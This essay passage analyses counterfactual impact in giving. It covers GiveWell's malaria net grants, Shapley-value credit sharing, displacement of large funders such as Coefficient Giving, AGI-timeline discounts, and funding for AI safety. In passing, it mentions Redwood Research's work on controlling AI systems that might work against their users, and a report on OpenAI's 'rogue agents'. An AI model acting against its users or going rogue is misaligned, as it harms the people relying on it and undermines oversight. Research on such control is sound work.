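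Something similar happened with US money more widely. In a podcast from GiveWell (2025), its research director said that by December 2025 the government had reinstated most of that year's funding for life-saving health programmes, and Congress had appropriated the same amount for 2026. She said the cuts hadn't led GiveWell to raise its bar because only about 5% to 10% of US health aid would have met that bar even if the money had been spent perfectly, and much of that part seemed to have survived. A cut lowers p for every programme that loses its funder, but most of those programmes were already below GiveWell's bar.

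During the freeze, GiveWell relied less on guesses by making some grants recoverable. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* reports that in April 2025 the organization recommended about $3.2 million in recoverable grants and reallocated funds to prepare malaria-medicine campaigns in six African countries. Charities had to return unspent money from the recoverable grants if US funding resumed before the campaign. Such a grant pays mainly when the other funder doesn't, so nobody has to estimate p very precisely. But a funder who knows about the guarantee has less reason to resume funding quickly.

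### The $276 million grant for nets in Congo

In August 2026, GiveWell announced its largest grant, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to provide nets across all 26 provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the grant will lead to the distribution of 92 million nets and avert about 67,000 deaths. GiveWell thinks 46 million of those nets would not be distributed without the grant.

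GiveWell's case rests partly on a rule that limits each country to 10% of the Global Fund's malaria money, while Congo has about 11% of the world's malaria deaths. I find this more persuasive than an interview, because the cap applies even if the Fund wants to give more.

GiveWell expects roughly 16 provinces to get mass net campaigns that they would otherwise miss in this cycle, according to *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*. Coefficient Giving (2026), which contributed $212 million from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, says that 10 provinces would have gone unfunded. The two figures add up to 26, the number of provinces in Congo, so someone may have confused the provinces that gain with those that don't. GiveWell is also unsure which provinces would have missed out, because Congo's malaria programme was still planning and might have handed out fewer nets per household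 or relied on clinics.

Even if another funder would have supplied half the nets anyway, paying for that half can still be useful, because the other funder can spend its savings on delivery. One funder often buys nets while another pays to deliver them. In Chad, the Global Fund had committed to buying and delivering nets in eight provinces. GiveWell expected its own nets to let the Global Fund buy fewer and put the savings into delivery, so that together they could cover 16 provinces.

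The Congo grant works in a similar way. It includes $60 million for distribution, about 30% of the total distribution cost, and GiveWell expects the Global Fund to cover most of the rest. That implies a full cost of around $416 million, or $4.50 a net. At that price, the grant's $276 million would buy and deliver about 61 million nets. GiveWell's figure of 46 million is three-quarters of that, and the difference could reflect either displaced money or nets that would have reached people through other channels.

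### Who gets the credit

When one funder buys nets and another pays to deliver them, the campaign needs both. If each funder counts everything that would not have happened without it, each can claim credit for the whole campaign. By the same method, neither can claim any credit if either would have paid for everything alone.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids both results by averaging what each party adds over every order in which they could join. With two funders, the second to join adds everything if both are necessary, and the first adds everything if either would be enough. Each funder comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets half the credit in both cases.

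| Case | Each funder's counterfactual claim | Sum of the claims | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 100% | 200% | 50% each |
| Either sufficient | 0% | 0% | 50% each |

Nuño Sempere argued for this method in a 2019 EA Forum post, *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*. One of his examples is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. The world would have had calculus even if one of them had not, so a counterfactual account gives neither man any credit. Shapley values divide the credit between them, in shares that always add up to the total.

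He also argued that counterfactual reasoning can lead people to choose badly. Suppose two donors have $1 million each. Together they could fund a campaign that averts 300 deaths, or each could fund a smaller one that averts 200. Counterfactual reasoning favours the joint campaign, because it credits each donor with all 300 averted deaths, since the campaign needs both of them. But the two small campaigns would avert 400 deaths in total. Shapley values favour the small campaigns, because they credit each donor with 200 averted deaths for a small campaign and only 150 for the joint one.

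Joey Savoie, a charity founder, had raised a related worry on the same forum in 2018, in *Triple counting impact in EA*. Several organisations may influence the same donor, and each may count the whole donation as its own impact. Suppose three groups each spend $40,000 influencing a donor who then gives $100,000, but who would have given nothing if any one of them had been missing. Each group reports raising $2.50 for every dollar it spent, even though together they spent $120,000 to raise $100,000.

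The usual reply is that donors deciding where to give need to know what their gift will change, which they can't learn from their share of the credit. If the Global Fund has committed to delivery and needs somebody to buy nets, a donor who buys them makes the whole campaign happen. If the Fund will run the campaign anyway, the donor adds only what the Fund does with the money it saves. The donor's Shapley share is half in both cases, even though the grant is nearly redundant in the second.

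Maximising one's Shapley share can also lead to a worse choice. If the other donor in an example like Sempere's has irrevocably committed to the joint campaign, joining it brings the total to 300 deaths averted, while funding a small campaign brings the total to only 200. A donor maximising their Shapley share would still pick the small campaign.

I think the reply works for a single donor who can take other people's plans as given. It doesn't fully answer Savoie's worry, because his three groups could each reason correctly at the margin and still waste $20,000 between them. They also need to ask what would change if all three acted differently, which is still a counterfactual question, but about the group. Shapley values are a reasonable way to share credit afterwards, or to agree beforehand on who pays what.

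GiveWell's discounts are based on what would have happened without a grant, but in its model for Ituri, GiveWell also splits credit between grants to avoid double counting. Although the $9.6 million grant paid only for delivering nets, GiveWell divided it by the full cost of buying and delivering them, about $24 per young child reached. GiveWell therefore credits this grant with reaching 400,000 children, about half of those the campaign should reach, and credits the rest to the earlier grant for the nets.

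### Splitting the bill with a large funder

Small donors face the same problem when a much larger funder supports the same charities. In 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project, since renamed Coefficient Giving, proposed to fill only a fixed "fair share" of each charity's funding gap. If it had filled whatever gap other donors left, their gifts would only have saved it money. With a fixed share, an extra dollar from a small donor was supposed to give the charity an extra dollar.

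Carl Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell on the project, objected in 2016 that this works only if unfilled gaps disappear at the end of the year. If they carry over and the large funder pays half of what remains each year, a small donor who gives $100 now shrinks next year's gap by $100. The large funder then gives $50 less that year, $25 less the year after, and $12.50 less in the third year, so after three years the donor has added only $12.50 to the charity's total funding.

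If some opportunities expire, more of the gift's effect lasts. When a share *x* of the unfilled gap expires each year before the large funder pays half of the rest, the lasting effect of a dollar is 2*x* / (1 + *x*). A $100 gift then has a lasting effect of about $18 if 10% expires each year, $40 if 25% does, and $67 if half does. One reader pointed out that early money can also help a young charity grow, which makes next year's gap bigger, and Shulman agreed.

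How much this matters depends on r. Shulman thought the large funder's money had a good chance of doing more good elsewhere than at the Against Malaria Foundation, in which case displacing it is no loss. More recently, Coefficient Giving expected its 2026 funding to bring the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's last grants roughly level with Coefficient Giving's bar. If so, a small donor who displaces Coefficient Giving's money frees it for something about as good.

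The large funder's share is growing quickly. On 30 November 2026 Coefficient Giving committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria (Otis Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). The same day the Global Fund (2026) announced a partnership with GiveWell, starting with $55 million for malaria programmes in African countries. Working together may help GiveWell find out what the Fund would have paid for anyway, but it also makes GiveWell's money easier to predict, which gives the Fund more reason to plan its own spending around it.

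## The same question about grants for AI safety

Both of GiveWell's discounts have counterparts in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Without a grant, a researcher might have done much the same work at a university or an AI company, just as a child might have got a capsule at a clinic. Another funder might also have paid for the work, as the Global Fund might have paid for nets. But no survey can count the research that would exist without a grant, and there is no control group of unfunded laboratories. The benefits are also harder to add up, because a second team working on the same problem may add nothing or may find what the first team missed, whereas a second shipment of nets protects about as many people as the first. Even a donor who knew the chance of displacing another funder would still have to guess what that funder's money would achieve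 elsewhere.

### Who pays for the work

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder, and it mostly spends the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

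| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly Jaan Tallinn's money | $34 million | $20–40 million |

The 2026 figures, except Coefficient's, are rough mid-year estimates. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess at how much of a $1 billion pledge will go to safety. The pledge also covers health research and AI's effects on jobs and children's mental health (Fortune, 2026). The table omits the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, because it has historically given only about $6 million a year.

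The table leaves out governments and AI companies, which also pay for safety research. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says in an interview (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that government institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere have struggled to keep staff.

On these figures, Coefficient's share of the five funders' giving falls from about three-quarters in 2025 to a little under 60% in 2026. At that share, its decisions still determine how much difference most other donors' grants make.

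### When a gift displaces the large funder

The funging formula also applies to AI safety grants. Suppose a grant does three times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the least valuable one it still makes. A small donor's dollar is then worth three of Good Ventures' marginal dollars if Good Ventures certainly wouldn't have paid in the donor's place, two if there was a 50% chance it would have, and one if it certainly would have.

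Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI-safety grants. Part of the reason is that Good Ventures turns down some good grants. Benjamin Todd, who helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding by late 2024, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and the online forum LessWrong. Todd guessed in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that such groups could reach only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher.

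Neither Coefficient nor Todd shows a calculation, and Coefficient was trying to attract donors. The ranges also measure different things: Coefficient's covers only the grants it picks out for others, while Todd's covers everything near the bar in the neglected categories. Still, a funder with more than half the money probably leaves some good grants unfunded when it rules out whole categories.

The categories Good Ventures excludes can change, though. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who posts as lukeprog described the limits on right-of-centre policy work as fuzzy and likely to shift, and Good Ventures has since become willing to consider more of it. A donor who relies on an old list of exclusions may therefore fund work that Good Ventures would have funded anyway.

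Policy groups have another reason to want small donors. A net works the same whoever bought it, but a conservative think tank is more persuasive when its funders are conservative, and a group that lobbies in Brussels benefits from having European funders. Many grantees also want to get less than half their money from any single source. If Good Ventures already gives such a group as much as that limit allows and is willing to give more, each dollar from other donors lets Good Ventures give about one more dollar.

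This is leverage in GiveWell's sense, so the same subtraction applies. If the grant is worth three times Good Ventures' marginal grant, the outside dollar does 3 units of good and the Good Ventures dollar it unlocks does 3 instead of 1, so the total gain is 5. If the grant is no better than the marginal one, unlocking Good Ventures' dollar adds nothing. Coefficient's range of 2 to 5 already accounts for these matches, so a donor shouldn't double it.

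Some groups have no such limit or don't manage to keep to it. Todd wrote that organisations eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from it. A gift to one of them is much more likely to displace Coefficient's money, since Coefficient can fill any remaining gap.

### What grantmakers and grantees report

In 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its direct grants to the Long-Term Future Fund with a temporary match, adding $2 for every $1 from other donors. It had previously supplied about 40% of the fund's money, according to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*. A $1 gift therefore put $3 into the fund, but the gift's value depended on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with its $2. The gift was worth $1 to the fund's cause if that $2 would have done as much good elsewhere, and $3 if it would have done no good. Open Philanthropy would match at most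 $1.75 million in donations. At one point donors had given $1.28 million, and a fund manager guessed there was a 60% chance they would reach the limit. If other donors were going to reach it anyway, a further gift would bring in no extra matching money.

The fund has also published disguised descriptions of applications it narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for an independent researcher. These help donors judge what another dollar would buy, but they don't show whether the researcher would have found another funder or done the work unpaid.

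The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evidence is closer to what a donor needs. In the round that Todd worked on, the fund allocated over $19 million, against a target of $5–15 million. It then named the organisations that would have received more if it had given away another $5 million or $10 million. Todd warned that the list was not very reliable, because the people choosing the grants had put less effort into that part. Still, the list identifies groups that one informed funder wanted to support further but didn't.

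At Coefficient Giving, staff time has been scarcer than money. Its technical AI-safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The team's headcount tripled over roughly the same period, and one staff member thought the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. If so, the team missed good proposals in 2024 because nobody had time to look at them, and another donor who funded one would probably not have displaced any other funding. Coefficient has said that it was slow to expand this work and was glad a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already active.

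That gap may be closing. Speed used to be one of the small donor's main advantages, but a typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. However, it still says staff time is the main limit on its work and expects to keep rejecting good proposals.

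Success stories are weaker evidence of what an additional dollar would achieve. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers that began with five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But it accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and people that capable and interested might well have entered the field without it. If 50% of them would have, the programme raised the share by about 30 percentage points. MATS could roughly estimate the true figure by tracking applicants it narrowly rejected. The early grant also created an opportunity that hadn't existed, and a donor who adds to a budget of millions today can't do the same.

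A similar problem arises with Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems that might work against their users. Berger told Smith that Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is plausible, but Redwood might have found donors other than Coefficient, or its staff might have done related work elsewhere.

Grantees seldom say publicly what they would have done without a grant. The research organisation FAR.AI announced commitments of over $30 million for 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, and said the money enabled a major expansion (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). It didn't say which part of the expansion would have gone ahead if one funder had dropped out, so each funder could claim credit for the whole expansion.

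One animal charity reports that in its first two years, funders offered it more than it requested, so when an individual gave, it asked the funders for less. Later it outgrew its main funder's usual grants, and individual gifts began to help it grow. The same gift could therefore have added almost nothing one year and its full value a year or two later. Fast-growing AI safety groups may go through the same change, and a group can usually tell a donor which stage it has reached.

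### When a funder disappears

A large funder's withdrawal also gives evidence about replacement. The FTX Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which collapsed in November 2022. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, puts the fund's grants at $132 million. While it lasted, the fund greatly increased the money available for AI safety, and people left their jobs to start projects. After the collapse, funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, with many more people competing for it. One observer guessed that hundreds had made career decisions they came to regret.

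The best-documented gap is in nuclear security. The fund had planned to give about $10 million a year for work on nuclear weapons policy, and Longview had hired two specialists to direct it. After the collapse, Longview's programme had only about $500,000 to allocate in 2023. Open Philanthropy did not replace the lost funding, but raised its bar for grants and concentrated on AI and biosecurity.

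So other funders replaced perhaps a twentieth of that money in the first year, which suggests that the fund's grants there would have displaced very little. But 2022 was an unusually bad year to find replacement funding, because shares in Meta, the source of much of Good Ventures' wealth, had also fallen steeply. Other funders might have filled more of the same gap in a year when they were growing.

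Good Ventures' own withdrawals had a milder outcome. They affected less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and other funders knew about them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund exceeded its target partly in response, but Todd reported that gaps remained. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, still had a major shortfall, and Non-Trivial, which works with high-school students, was $1 million short.

### Money that may never be spent

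*Despite billions of extra funding* argues that small donors who displace a large funder can still roughly match its cost-effectiveness. This holds only if the large funder spends the money it saves while that money can still do good. Many people in AI safety think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people, could arrive within a few years. If money is useless after AGI arrives, whatever the large funder still holds then is wasted, including the money small donors saved it.

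We can estimate the loss with a simple model in which a funder spends a fixed share *f* of its starting capital each year and AGI arrives in *T* years. The share of a displaced dollar that the funder spends before AGI arrives is *f* × *T*, up to 100%. At 5% a year, that share is half if AGI arrives in ten years and a fifth if it arrives in four.

An early version of the argument applied this to Open Philanthropy's global health grants, using forecasts that gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039. On average, a gift that displaced the funder was worth 55% of its face value. With a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030, this fell to about 35%. At 55%, if a small donor completely displaces the large funder, a programme rated 10x is worth only 5.5x to that donor, so a 6x programme that the large funder would never support is a better choice.

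The model assumes complete displacement. If the chance of displacement is 40%, the 55% applies only to that part, and the gift keeps 82% of its value (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.55). Money might also remain useful for some years after AGI if the economy changes slowly. Allowing for that raised the 55% by about five percentage points. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that large donors should hold most of their money until AI progress becomes explosive, when the money could buy a lot of AI labour for good causes. On that view, unspent money could be worth more than money spent now. Critics reply that by then people may have lost control of events, or so much other money may be available that a donor's share hardly matters.

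The assumption of a fixed spending rate has become the least accurate. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that expecting powerful AI sooner leads the organization to spend its global health money faster. Its AI-safety commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025, while Good Ventures' available assets had grown by only about 50% since the end of 2023, as Coefficient Giving reported in December 2025.

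A small donor's impact, though, depends on how soon the large funder spends the dollar that the gift frees. In global health, Coefficient can pass the money to GiveWell with little extra work. In AI safety, it is short of staff, and a gift to a group it has already vetted saves it money but little staff time. The freed dollar may therefore go unspent for longer in AI safety than in global health. Coefficient can get around the staff shortage by giving trusted groups much larger grants, and it has begun to do so, with over $70 million for Redwood across two years. That makes a 55% or 35% discount look too steep today, but there is still a reason to apply some discount.

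### Wealth from AI companies

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public in November 2026. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). One per cent of that would be more than Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

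Little of the money is available yet, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders can't sell some of their shares for up to a year. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, but many can't give most of it before spring 2027. They may then leave it in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no payout deadline.

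Anthropic matches employees' gifts with up to three shares for each one pledged. Unlike Open Philanthropy's matching money, these shares would mostly have stayed with the company's investors instead of going to another charity, so there is much less to subtract for what they would have done otherwise.

Small gifts may be unusually valuable before any of this money arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who has run a biosecurity project, argued this in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Suppose others will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor plans to add $100,000 each year. Giving the full $200,000 this year instead would raise this year's budget by 9% and lower next year's by only 1%. Kaufman wished he had given more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

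The argument weakens if large funders also act on it. Coefficient is already spending faster because it expects new donors, so the pledges can increase displacement today even if nobody honours them. If the money doesn't arrive, groups that hired in anticipation of it could face the same funding shortage as after FTX collapsed.

How the new donors choose will matter as much as how much they give. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the shared funds that Coefficient now runs for people giving over $250,000 a year. Donors who use those funds will mostly support work that Coefficient already likes. That makes it more likely that others would have paid for the same work without a small donor's gift, and it changes little for the groups Coefficient declines. Organisations that campaign to halt AI development seem especially unlikely to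 benefit from Anthropic's wealth.

The new money also makes the field's budget depend on the companies it scrutinises. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI shares would cut funding for independent checks on AI. In such a year, a donor whose wealth comes from elsewhere would displace the least funding from others, because the funders who might otherwise have paid would all be poorer.
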